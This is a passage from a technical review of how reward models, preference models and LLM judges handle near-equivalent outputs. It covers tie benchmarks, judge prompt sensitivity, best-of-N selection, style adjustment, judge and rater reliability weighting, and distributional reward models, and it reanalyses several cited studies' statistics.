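| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1 | 81.2 |
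| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 81.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 4B | 75.5 | 67.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.4 | 67.2 |

The model with the best average was well behind the leader on Ties, and models with averages around 76 differed there by about 20 points. An average is therefore a poor guide to how a model treats equally good answers, which limits newer comparisons that report only averages, such as the main one in Wang and colleagues' September 2026 paper. Small differences on Ties don't mean much either, because with 102 prompts, a result near 80 has a margin of error of roughly 8 points.

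Malik and colleagues trained models on two collections of preferences, separately and together. Combining the collections raised the Ties score for every base model they tried this with, most of all for Qwen 2.5 7B, which scored 62.4 with one collection, 56.0 with the other and 87.6 with both.

Repeated passes through the data had mixed effects. At the highest learning rate, the Ties result for one base model fell from 40.3 after one pass to 31.1 after three, as we would expect if the model was memorising arbitrary labels. But at the lowest learning rate, it rose from 45.5 to 50.2.

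All of these prompts have short answers that are clearly right or wrong, so a model can pass by recognising correct answers and giving little weight to anything else. Passing doesn't show whether it would also give similar scores to two good summaries that cover different parts of a post.

### Infinity-Chat's similar pairs

Jiang and colleagues tested models on longer, more open-ended answers. Their dataset, Infinity-Chat, includes 10 pairs of replies to each of 50 prompts, and 25 people rated each pair, giving 12,500 judgments. The researchers correlated the raters' average preference with the difference between a model's scores for the two replies, first for all 500 pairs and then for subsets that people found more similar in quality.

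For the preference model that did best overall, the correlation fell from 0.404 on all pairs to 0.205 on the most similar 60%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that models agree less with people when answers are similar in quality, and suggest that this is because developers train them on pairs with clearer differences.

A correlation can fall this much even if the model is no worse at judging close pairs. Height predicts weight quite well among all adults, but poorly among adults who are all within two centimetres of each other, because other causes of weight then matter more. If *r* is the correlation in the full set, and *u* is the spread of human preferences in the subset divided by their spread in the full set, the expected correlation in the subset is

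*r*′ = *ur* / √(1 − *r*² + *u*²*r*²)

If average preferences follow a bell curve centred on zero and the subset contains the 60% of pairs closest to zero, then *u* is 0.46 and the formula gives the values in the last column.

| What produced the score | All 500 pairs | Most similar 300 | Expected from the narrower range alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B preference model | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
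| INF-ORM 70B preference model | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Nemotron 70B preference model | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B preference model | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o, rating overall quality | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Tulu 3 70B, probability of the reply | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

On these assumptions, the narrower range explains the whole fall in every row except Skywork's, and random error, about 0.06 for a correlation from 300 pairs, could account for that exception. The assumptions probably overstate the effect somewhat, because Jiang and colleagues chose the subset by how many raters called the replies similar, which would leave a wider range of average preferences than choosing the smallest averages. But even with *u* = 0.6, the formula predicts a fall at least as large as the observed one in four of the six rows. The formula is only an approximation here, since the paper's tables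 label the correlations as rank correlations.

These figures therefore provide little evidence that preference models are especially weak on close pairs, but they do show that the scores poorly predict which of two similar replies people prefer. If the data are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.205 means that the model and the average rater favour the same reply about 57% of the time, compared with 63% for a correlation of 0.404.

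The scores in the last row come from an ordinary language model and measure only the probability that model assigned to each reply, not the reply's quality. They still tracked human preferences better than the scores from any of the preference models, both on the full set and on the similar pairs.

### Choosing the best of many drafts

In best-of-N selection, a small difference in scores can have a large effect because the system picks the highest-scoring draft, however small its lead. Suppose a system writes 16 equally good drafts, each with an independent 50% chance of containing a bulleted list, and the preference model adds 0.20 to the scores of drafts with lists because raters chose them 55% of the time in its training data. If nothing else affects the scores, the selected draft will have a list unless none of the 16 does, which has a 1 in 65,536 chance of happening. If other random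 errors in the scores have a standard deviation of 0.20, the selected draft will still have a list nearly 90% of the time.

The winning score is misleading too. If the drafts are equally good and their scores differ only by random error, the highest of 16 scores will on average be 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. A developer who looks only at scores will mistake this for an improvement.

Malik and colleagues had 113 preference models choose among 16 drafts for each task in seven sets, which included mathematics, coding and factual questions. A preference model's average score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with how well its choices did. Scores on Ties predicted this less well, perhaps because few of the tasks depended on treating good answers equally. The researchers had to use a relatively weak system to write the drafts, because with stronger systems so many of the 16 drafts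 were correct that the choice of preference model made little difference.

Adding drafts can also make the selected answer worse. Wang and colleagues tested preference models with up to about 30 drafts. As the number grew, some models' accuracy levelled off or fell because high scores increasingly came from model errors. Their own model kept improving on average.

As a precaution, a system can abstain when the top two drafts are too close. Wang and colleagues estimated the chance that the runner-up was really better, and left out the 30% of cases where this chance was highest. Accuracy on the remaining cases rose by an average of 2.8 percentage points across five sets of tasks. An ordinary preference model could also abstain when its top two scores are close, so this gain doesn't show that predicting a spread is necessary. When the system must return a draft, choosing at random among those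 with nearly equal scores would at least avoid favouring the same irrelevant feature every time.

### Training another model on the scores

When developers use the scores to train a language model, they usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If training reaches the best possible trade-off between the two, the probability of each answer is

new probability ∝ original probability × e^(*r*/β)

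where β is the strength of the penalty. Malik and colleagues used β = 0.05. With that value, a score advantage of 0.20 multiplies an answer's odds by e⁴, or about 55. A model that originally used a bulleted list half the time would end up using one 98% of the time, because 55% of undecided raters happened to choose lists. Real training usually stops well short of this point, and developers often rescale the scores first, but the pressure is in the same direction. If the model scores "red" slightly above "green", the same process makes the trained model name red almost every time.

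Developers can't rule out such effects by choosing the preference model with the highest benchmark score. In Malik and colleagues' training experiments, the language model started with an average score of 54.1 on nine sets of tasks. Training with any of nine preference models, whose RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, raised that average to about 60, and the higher-scoring models had no clear advantage. Another preference model scored 72.9 on the benchmark but raised the average only to 54.5. It was built from a different base model than the language model being trained, and the researchers found that this kind of mismatch sharply reduced the gains.

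They also found that preference models slightly favour text written by their own base model. When two answers are equally good, this bias could determine which one training reinforces.

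## Language models as judges, and the surface features that decide close calls

A general language model can judge outputs without training on comparisons, because the evaluator can describe the task in ordinary language. The criteria are therefore easy to change, but the verdicts also depend on the wording of the instructions.

### How a judge reaches a verdict

Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares chatbots on difficult prompts, has a typical procedure. Its default instructions, which Yorke (2026) reproduces in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, give the judge a user's prompt and two replies and tell it to:

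1. write its own answer to the prompt
2. compare both replies with that answer and correct any mistakes
3. consider whether the replies are helpful, relevant and concise, and creative where that matters
4. look for important information that they leave out
5. explain its judgment and then give a verdict

In Arena-Hard, the judge gives one of five verdicts: A is significantly better, A is slightly better, tie, B is slightly better, or B is significantly better. Software extracts the last label in the judge's output. Arena-Hard then repeats the comparison with the replies in the opposite order to reduce position bias. In its own scoring, a significant preference counts as three wins, a slight preference as one win, and a tie as half a win.

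### Reading probabilities instead of verdicts

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. Most evaluators use only the verdict that the judge prints, but the probabilities contain more information. If the judge scores outputs from 1 to 9, the evaluator can take an average weighted by probability:

score = Σ *k* · P(*k*) / Σ P(*k*)

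where P(*k*) is the probability of the token for score *k*. Suppose a judge gives one summary a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and another a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. It will print 7 for both, which is a tie, but the averages are 7.4 and 6.6.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested four judges on RewardBench and MT-Bench. The average of a judge's verdict distribution was more accurate than its most likely verdict in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench answers separately, its most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and the averages picked the right answer in 72% of those ties. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, tied on 35% of pairs, and its averages picked the right answer in 69% of those ties.

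These results don't show that averages work well on near-equivalent outputs. Every RewardBench pair has a labelled winner, and for MT-Bench the researchers measured accuracy only on the 1,132 of 1,814 pairs where the human votes were unanimous. Like other continuous scores, averages almost never tie, even when two answers are equally good.

Asking a judge to explain its reasoning before the verdict removes much of the information in its probabilities, because the explanation settles the verdict. With a brief explanation first, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution on RewardBench fell from 0.103 to 0.039, on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama 3.1 8B's average scores were 72.7% accurate with an explanation and 79.3% without one. But when the prompt asked directly which answer was better, small judges were often less accurate without an explanation. The accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter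 judge on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% with an explanation to 33.4% without one, which is worse than guessing.

The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) reports that longer reasoning has made judges significantly more accurate and fairer. The loss that Wang and colleagues found may therefore occur only with brief explanations from older models.

Averaging also does little when a judge puts nearly all its probability on one number. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, had models rate political texts from 1 to 9. Llama 3.3 70B did this when rating campaign advertisements for negativity, giving most of them a 1 or an 8, and its averages stayed bunched. Still, averaged ratings generally ranked texts at least as well as pairwise comparisons by the same models when the prompt included five worked examples. The benefit that people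 get from comparing may therefore not carry over to a language model whose probabilities are available.

Many commercial services reveal few token probabilities or none. When Licht and colleagues used GPT-4o, which returned only the 20 most likely tokens, at least one of the nine possible scores was typically missing for more than 90% of texts. The missing scores must have been unlikely ones, so the averages may not have changed much.

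### Varying Arena-Hard's judge

Yorke measured how much the instructions matter by changing them while keeping the replies fixed. The study, from October 2026, used 500 Arena-Hard prompts with one reply each from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini, and GPT-4.1 was the judge. The instructions varied in three ways:

- The judge used either Arena-Hard's criteria or criteria that put accuracy first.
- It either reasoned before the verdict or gave only the verdict.
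- It either received no description of the task or read that the prompt came from a coding-assistance task.

This gives eight setups. Yorke ran the default setup three times and the others twice, always at temperature zero, which is meant to make a model's output as repeatable as possible. Yorke then averaged the results from the two orders to score each prompt as a win for one model or a tie.

Rerunning the default setup changed 21.2% of the outcomes but moved the overall score by only about one point out of 100. Between the first two runs, the outcome changed on 105 prompts, 56 in favour of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 in favour of o3-mini, so the changes mostly cancelled out.

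Yorke estimated the effect of new instructions by subtracting the average rerun rate of the two setups from the share of outcomes that differed between them.

| Change from the default | Change in score | Outcomes that differ | Average rerun rate | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding description | +0.47 | 23.3% | 19.5% | 3.8 points |
| Accuracy first | −0.49 | 26.9% | 20.2% | 6.7 points |
| Verdict only | −4.09 | 41.6% | 13.4% | 28.2 points |
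| All three | −3.71 | 44.3% | 12.3% | 32.0 points |

Asking for only the verdict had by far the largest effect, mainly because the tie rate rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. Only 4.0% of prompts switched from one model to the other. This setup also dropped the instructions to write an answer and correct mistakes, so the missing reasoning didn't necessarily cause the effect. The verdicts were more repeatable, with 5.6% changing on a rerun, but the study had no human labels to check whether they were better.

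The coding description mostly affected the mathematics prompts, for which it was false. On coding prompts, the 2.2-point excess could have been due to chance.

Close pairs were the least stable. Rerunning changed the outcome 43.4% of the time for prompts that a separate run of the default setup had rated as exact ties, compared with about 5% for prompts where that run had shown a strong preference. The two models were nearly even overall, so a less balanced pair of models would probably have produced fewer changes.

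Replacing the judge could also change many outcomes while barely changing the overall score. In an earlier experiment in May, the overall scores given by Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 differed by only 0.18 points, but the two judges reached different outcomes on 38.3% of prompts.

For a few prompts, Yorke could check the replies. On one programming problem, o3-mini's program passed all three worked examples and GPT-4.1 mini's failed all three, yet the default judge gave GPT-4.1 mini a decisive win. A repeat in August reversed the verdict. On three other prompts, both replies passed the available checks, and each model won under at least one setup. A preference model trained on such verdicts would learn to rank one correct answer below another.

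### Judges that call almost everything a tie

How often a judge declares a tie can depend more on the model and prompt than on the outputs. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, had 12 models compare 13,952 pairs of short arguments on logic, rhetoric and how well they help resolve a disagreement. They tried a bare instruction, an instruction with three examples, and an instruction with detailed criteria. People called 14.4% of the pairs a tie on logic. Some of the models' tie rates on the same question were:

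| Judge | Bare instruction | Three examples | Detailed criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 1.0% | 92.1% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 50.7% | 11.7% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.9% | 20.1% | 7.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.5% | 3.8% | 1.0% |

Mistral 7B almost stopped declaring ties once it was given the three examples, even though one of them was a tie. It then mostly favored one position, choosing the second argument for 94.6% of pairs on logic and the first for 85.3% on rhetoric. The ranking from these thousands of verdicts matched the human ranking less well than the ranking from the few pairs it had decided under the bare instruction, with an average correlation of 0.08 instead of 0.23.

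The criteria prompt included instructions to think step by step but output only the verdict, so the models couldn't write out their reasoning. This test therefore provides little evidence about judges that do.

Llama 3.3 70B with three examples agreed with people most often, although it rarely declared ties. On logic, it matched the human verdict on 53.0% of pairs. Ocampo and colleagues report this as a Cohen's kappa of 0.493, but their random baseline has a kappa of 0.288, when it should be close to zero. The usual formula, applied to the paper's verdict rates, gives Llama a kappa of about 0.19, which is weak agreement.

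### Ranking models by accuracy without an answer key

A judge that is unreliable on single pairs can still rank systems well. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, June 2026) tested this on five benchmarks with known answers, including grade-school mathematics and graduate-level science. Remeli and Hardt first ranked between 10 and 27 models per benchmark by accuracy. They then had a small model, gpt-oss-20b, compare pairs of answers without the answer key and pick the one it was more confident was correct, and they fitted Bradley-Terry scores to these picks.

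On four benchmarks, the two rankings had a Spearman correlation above 0.9 and ordered only 6% to 9% of model pairs differently. On the fifth, SimpleQA, the judge answered only 4.9% of the questions correctly. The pairwise ranking still put 80% of model pairs in the right order, compared with 62% when the same judge marked each answer right or wrong. When the judge was o3, which answered 59.3% of the questions correctly, marking answers separately worked about as well as comparing them.

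In about 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong. A ranking based only on these comparisons still agreed fairly well with accuracy, putting about 16% of model pairs in the wrong order. One reason was that some models repeated text after their final answer, which Remeli and Hardt call echo, and these models tended to be less accurate.

To check whether echo itself affected the verdict, they repeated the question and answer three times at the end of one of the answers. When neither answer was more correct than the other, o3 chose answer A 65% of the time without the added text, 29% when they added it to A, and 81% when they added it to B. When only one answer was right, the added text had no clear effect.

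So a cue that is irrelevant to whether two particular answers are correct can help rank the models that wrote them. It doesn't help someone choose between two correct answers, unless they want the tidier one. The study also tested only tasks with definite answers. It left out models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's, although Remeli and Hardt report that this filter had little effect.

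### Length, formatting, tone and self-preference

Users often prefer longer replies, and in Chang and colleagues' sample they chose the longer one about 65% of the time. Length alone doesn't explain this, because longer replies often contain more of what the user wanted.

"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" (2023) tested the effect of padding by adding a reworded copy of a list to answers that already contained it. The early judges GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 91.3% of 23 cases, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4. Together with o3's preference against echo, this suggests that extra text helps mainly when the judge mistakes it for extra content.

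Headings, bold type and lists can also affect close calls, but their influence on a ranking may be small. When Remeli and Hardt corrected for these features and for length, the ranking's agreement with accuracy improved only slightly. The correction might have mattered more on open-ended prompts, where judges have no right answer to check against.

Ocampo and colleagues warn that a judge may rate an argument's logic by how confidently it is phrased, though they didn't measure this. The risk is greatest when the judge can't check the claims, because it may then rate a confident wrong answer above a cautious correct one.

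Judges may also favour text from their own model. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4's answers had a win rate about 10% higher when GPT-4 judged them than when humans did, and Claude-v1's answers had one about 25% higher when Claude-v1 judged them. GPT-3.5 showed no such preference, and the researchers said they had too little data to establish a general bias. Remeli and Hardt found that correcting for a preference for the judge's own model family barely changed their rankings.

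### The preference for typical text

People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this preference breaks ties between equally good answers and makes trained models write less varied text. They write the score that raters' preferences imply as

*r* = *r*_true + α log π_ref

where *r*_true is the answer's real usefulness, π_ref is the probability that a base model (one trained only to predict text) gives to the answer, and α is the strength of the preference for typical text.

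Training multiplies an answer's original probability by e^(*r*/β), where β is again the strength of the penalty. Among equally useful answers, this gives

new probability ∝ π_ref^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose a base model tells three equally funny jokes with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With γ = 2, these become 66%, 24% and 11%. With γ = 5, the first joke's probability is 92%. The model has learned to repeat the first joke even though it is no funnier than the others.

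Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated chatbot replies separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the more typical reply was rated more helpful. They measured typicality with two different base models, which gave α values of 0.57 and 0.65, each with an error of 0.07. If we read 0.57 as an effect on the Bradley-Terry scale, a reply whose tokens are on average 50% more probable would win about 56% of comparisons with an equally correct one.

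This is good evidence that typical replies get higher ratings, but weaker evidence that the ratings are biased. Two replies can be equally correct while one is clearer or more complete, and clear writing may also be more predictable, so part of α could be a preference for better answers.

The estimate also can't be put directly into the formula for γ, because Zhang and colleagues measured the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of *L* tokens each, the estimate gives γ = 1 + α/(*L*β). With α = 0.57 and β = 0.05, putting α straight into the original formula gives γ = 12.4, but for answers of 100 tokens γ is only 1.11. Typical answers would still gain, but much less than under the original formula.

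The proposed remedy, verbalized sampling, is a prompt that asks for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, along with their probabilities. In creative writing, the resulting outputs were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from asking for one answer at a time. Trained models can evidently still produce varied text, but this doesn't show that raters' taste made their output less varied. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the prompt did about as well as, or worse than, simply asking for all the answers, so the gain may not come from stating probabilities.

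Fine-tuning does not always make outputs less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can be more varied than the text they should imitate, depending on the model and dataset. That result concerns training on example answers. The paper accepts that training on preferences has reduced variety, and that a preference for conventional replies can persist no matter how much data developers collect.

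### Adjusting scores for style

Arena tries to separate style from the rest of quality by adding a style term, *w* · *x*, to the Bradley-Terry log-odds, in the same way as the term for position. Here *x* lists the differences between the two replies in length and number of headings, bold passages and lists, and *w* gives the effect of each difference on the vote. The analyst estimates *w* and the scores together, then ranks the models by their scores alone.

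Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time, a lead of 0.41 in log-odds. If A's replies are always one unit longer, and a unit of length is worth 0.25, as estimated from votes across all the models, the adjusted lead is 0.16. A's predicted win rate when replies are of equal length is then 54%.

Estimating *w* requires each model's replies to vary in length. If every model always wrote replies of the same length, an analyst couldn't tell from the data whether a model won because it was good or because it was wordy. The method is therefore unsuitable for ranking individual outputs with a free score for each, because an output's length is fixed and any effect of length could be absorbed into its score. To correct for length in that case, an analyst has to estimate its effect from other data or have raters compare versions of the same text that differ only in length.

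A more basic objection is that style can be part of quality. A numbered list makes a recipe easier to follow, and a longer answer may be longer because it covers an exception that the shorter one missed. If such answers win because they are more useful, *w* will include that usefulness, and the adjustment will remove credit for real quality. Stiennon and colleagues told their labellers to consider concision and style.

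The adjusted ranking therefore estimates only how the models would compare if their replies had the same length and formatting. It helps identify a model that wins by padding its replies. The unadjusted ranking may be more relevant to someone choosing a chatbot to use as it is. A large difference between the two rankings is a reason to read some of the replies.

### Estimating how reliable each judge is

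With several judges, an analyst can also give more weight to the better ones. In January 2026, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, proposed adding one number per judge to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(judge *k* prefers A) = σ(γₖ(*s*_A − *s*_B))

γₖ, which is unrelated to the γ in the argument about typical text, measures how strongly judge *k* responds to differences in quality. If A's lead is 0.41, a judge with γₖ = 1 prefers A 60% of the time, one with γₖ = 2 prefers A 69% of the time, and one with γₖ = 0 chooses at random. On close pairs, the information in a vote is proportional to γₖ², so one vote from a judge with γₖ = 2 is worth about four from a judge with γₖ = 1.

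The method estimates the scores and the judges' reliability together, without needing correct answers. It gives a high γₖ to judges whose verdicts consistently fit the shared ranking. If all the outputs are equally good, however, γₖ doesn't affect the predictions, so the data can't show which judges are reliable. If the outputs are close but not equal, estimating reliability will take many comparisons.

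Xu and colleagues had ten language models judge replies from 20 chatbots in the Chatbot Arena data. The weighted ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.9955 with the ranking from human votes, compared with 0.9699 for equal weights. With 20 chatbots, swapping three separate pairs of neighbours in the ranking would give a correlation of 0.9955. The weighted ranking put GPT-4 first, ahead of Claude-v1, as people did at the time, but their scores were 0.728 and 0.725, each with a margin of error of about 0.21.

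The paper also reports narrower confidence intervals for the weighted scores, with an average width of 0.264 against 0.278. But the weighted scores are closer together, so their intervals are wider relative to the distance between the best and worst chatbots, at about 20% of that distance compared with 14%. In simulations, the weighted intervals contained the true scores about 95% of the time, while the unweighted ones did so less often as the data grew. The simulated votes came from the weighted model itself, so the test favoured it.

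A high γₖ shows that a judge agrees with the others, but they may all be wrong. If most judges prefer longer answers, those answers will rank higher in the shared ranking, and the method will give less weight to a judge that ignores length.

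## Why raters disagree

When seven labellers split 4 to 3 over the wedding-dress summaries, some of them may have skimmed the post, misread a summary or guessed. If so, a researcher should find the unreliable labellers and give their votes less weight. But if both sides read carefully and wanted different things from a summary, giving some votes less weight discounts real preferences.

### Disagreement as error

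Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, treat disagreement as error. Their method, BBQ, which they first released in October 2025, adds a reliability *q* for each rater to the Bradley-Terry model. With probability *q* the rater makes a real judgment, and otherwise the rater flips a coin:

P(rater picks A) = *q* · π_A / (π_A + π_B) + (1 − *q*) / 2

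A rater with *q* = 0.8 will therefore pick the worse output 10% of the time even when the right choice is obvious.

BBQ estimates the scores and the reliabilities together by repeating two steps. It first calculates the chance that each vote was a real judgment:

γ = *qy* / (*qy* + (1 − *q*)/2)

where *y* is the Bradley-Terry probability of that verdict. It then refits the scores, counting each vote in proportion to γ, and sets each rater's *q* to the average γ of that rater's votes. The method is Bayesian because it puts priors on the scores and on *q*. The prior on *q* stops a few odd votes from ruining a rater's estimate. For a rater with *q* = 0.8:

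| Bradley-Terry probability of the verdict | Chance that it was a real judgment |
|---|---|
| 95% | 88% |
| 60% | 83% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 40% | 76% |
| 5% | 29% |

Close pairs provide little evidence about which raters are reliable, as is also the case when weighting language-model judges. A project that ranks near-equivalent outputs would therefore have to include some easy pairs.

Aczel and colleagues saw their largest gains in a comparison of 28 image-compression systems. They resampled the raters 10,000 times and counted how often each method's top system matched the top system on an official contest leaderboard.

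| Raters | Bayesian Bradley-Terry | BBQ |
|---|---|---|
| Screened for eyesight and display quality | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| Unscreened | 23.6% | 61.4% |
| All | 75.3% | 99.3% |

The rest of the ranking hardly changed. With all raters, both methods had a Kendall correlation of 0.92 with the leaderboard. Aczel and Theis worked for Mabyduck, a company that sells this kind of ranking and paid for the image-compression study.

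The lowest possible *q* is zero, which means pure guessing, so the model can't represent a rater who consistently prefers the opposite of what most people prefer, and it gives that rater almost no influence. Some of the unscreened raters agreed with the final ranking less than half the time, which Aczel and colleagues count as noise. With fewer than 40 comparisons each, a few guessers will fall well below 50% by chance. But a rater who stays below 50% over many comparisons isn't guessing, and must either have different taste or have misunderstood the question. Poor eyesight or a bad screen could plausibly explain disagreement about image compression, but it is harder to assume that the minority is wrong about stories and advice.

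### Ten causes of divided votes

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, argue that most disagreement comes from taste or from different readings of the task. They studied two datasets of replies to prompts. Many of the prompts came from real users. In MultiPref (10,000 pairs), four annotators compared each pair and could call it a tie or say that one reply was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2 (12,000 pairs), three to five annotators scored each reply from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated a difference of one point as a slight preference and a larger one as significant. They also restored the high-disagreement pairs that the main release of HelpSteer2 had left out.

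One study classed a pair of replies as diverging if annotators preferred different replies and at least one of them had a significant preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were diverging, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. The definition leaves out pairs on which every annotator had at most a slight preference, which probably include many of the pairs closest in quality.

The researchers then read samples of the pairs that raters disagreed on and listed ten causes of disagreement, grouped into four classes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

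| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Replies interpret the prompt differently | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One reply complies and one refuses | 5% | 4% |
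| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False, broken or mistaken content | 14% | 24% |

For example, one user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One reply took 356 words to list factors to consider, and the other took 53 words to say that it depends on the person. Another user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One reply described itself as a server, while the other acted like one and showed a command prompt.

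Zhang and colleagues conclude that personal preferences and readings of the prompt influenced over 75% of the disagreements. However, the researchers had to judge the causes themselves, and when three of them independently labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, they agreed only moderately (kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2). The samples were also small, so many of the percentages could be off by about 10 points.

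A bigger problem is that this method can't detect carelessness. The replies don't show whether an annotator read them before choosing, and most pairs differ in length or formatting, so a reader can nearly always find another explanation for the disagreement. Even the "errors" class covers mistakes in the replies, which some annotators missed or minded less than others. Labelling pairs that annotators agreed on would have shown whether differences in length are more common when they disagree. The study is good evidence that taste and unclear prompts matter, but it doesn't measure how much of the disagreement came from annotator error.

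*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the possibility that some people have no preference until they have to choose, and then either make one up on the spot or answer without one. Such votes reflect neither error nor taste, so neither weighting raters by reliability nor preserving minority opinions makes much sense for them.

### Reward models on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a reward model scores pairs differently when annotators disagree about them. They trained one Bradley-Terry reward model on the majority verdict for each MultiPref pair, and another on every annotator's verdict. For each of 500 held-out pairs, they recorded the predicted probability that people prefer the reply the model scored higher. This probability is always at least 0.5, where 0.5 means a predicted tie.

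| Held-out pairs | Number | Trained on majority verdicts | Trained on all verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 127 | 0.786 | 0.669 |
| Agreed tie | 141 | 0.663 | 0.580 |
| Divided | 178 | 0.798 | 0.663 |
| Divided, with significant preferences on both sides | 74 | 0.820 | 0.690 |

The model trained on majority verdicts predicted preferences as strong for pairs that divided annotators as for pairs they agreed on. Even when most annotators had called a pair a tie, it predicted on average that about two-thirds of people would prefer one of the replies. Training on all the verdicts moved the predictions closer to an even split for every kind of pair, but they still didn't distinguish divided pairs from agreed ones.

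This may be because pairs that strongly divide people often differ in obvious ways, such as length (356 words against 53). A model that has learned to reward length will then give the two replies very different scores. The effect was weaker on HelpSteer2, with 0.722 for divided pairs and 0.751 for pairs with an agreed preference.

A prompted language-model judge gave similar results. On MultiPref, it picked a winner for 73.8% of the pairs that divided raters and 73.1% of the pairs where raters agreed on a preference. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner somewhat less often when raters were divided (57.3%) than when they agreed on a preference (64.6%).

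### Reward models that predict disagreement

The researchers' remedy was a *distributional reward model*, which predicts both an average score μ and a spread σ for each reply. The difference between two replies' scores then follows a normal distribution with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance

σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

Here ρ reflects the tendency of people who like one of two similar replies to like the other. During training, the researchers set it in proportion to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one of 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Training adjusts μ and σ so that the predicted share of each verdict matches its share among the annotators.

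Suppose two replies have the same average score and ρ is zero. If both spreads are 0.3, the model predicts that 76% of people will call the pair a tie and almost nobody will significantly prefer either reply. If both spreads are 1.5, it predicts that only 19% will call it a tie, while 24% will significantly prefer each reply. An ordinary reward model can't distinguish these two cases.

Zhang and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well the models detected pairs that strongly divided raters. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random divisive pair as more divisive than a random pair raters agreed on. Random guessing gives 0.5.

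| Model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority verdicts | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all verdicts | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Average and spread | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Predicted share of each score from 1 to 5 | not tested | 0.648 |

The best distributional model beat the ordinary ones at identifying divided pairs by about 0.16 AUROC on each dataset, and the version with an average and a spread was just as good at predicting which reply people preferred. Part of the gain arose because the researchers treated a small score difference as the sign of a divided pair, and the ordinary models did worse than guessing on that basis. On MultiPref, treating a large difference as the sign would have given the ordinary models 0.54 to 0.56. Each test set had only about 70 strongly divided pairs, so each figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.08. An AUROC of 0.65 is useful for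 choosing which pairs people should review, but too low to settle whether a particular pair is divided.

Zhang and colleagues used their HelpSteer2 model this way on WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests scored by a language-model judge. They read the 50 prompts that the model rated most divisive. In 21 of them, some systems had complied and others had refused, and the judge always preferred compliance. In six others, a system had asked the user to clarify an unclear request, and that system lost in five. A developer who deliberately chose to have a system refuse or ask for clarification in such cases would therefore rank lower on questions that divide people.

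Spreads are hard to learn from plain A-or-B votes because doubling every average and every spread leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. Zhang and colleagues' fixed thresholds for ties and strong preferences avoid this problem. Fang and colleagues instead add two yes-or-no labels for each reply, one for whether it clears a low bar and one for whether it clears a high bar. If the bars are at 0 and 1, and 84% of people say a reply clears the low one and 50% the high one, its average is 1 and its spread about 1. If the shares are 60% and 40%, the average is 0.5 and the spread about 2.

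In their experiments, though, the labels came from other reward models and language-model judges. A single score decided both labels for each reply, so the labels contained no information about how much people disagree.

### Two populations with the same total

Suppose half of a population prefers summary A and picks it 90% of the time, while the other half prefers B and picks A 10% of the time. A gets 50% of the votes. It would also get 50% from a population where everyone is indifferent and flips a coin. If each person votes once, we can't distinguish the two populations from the votes on this pair alone.

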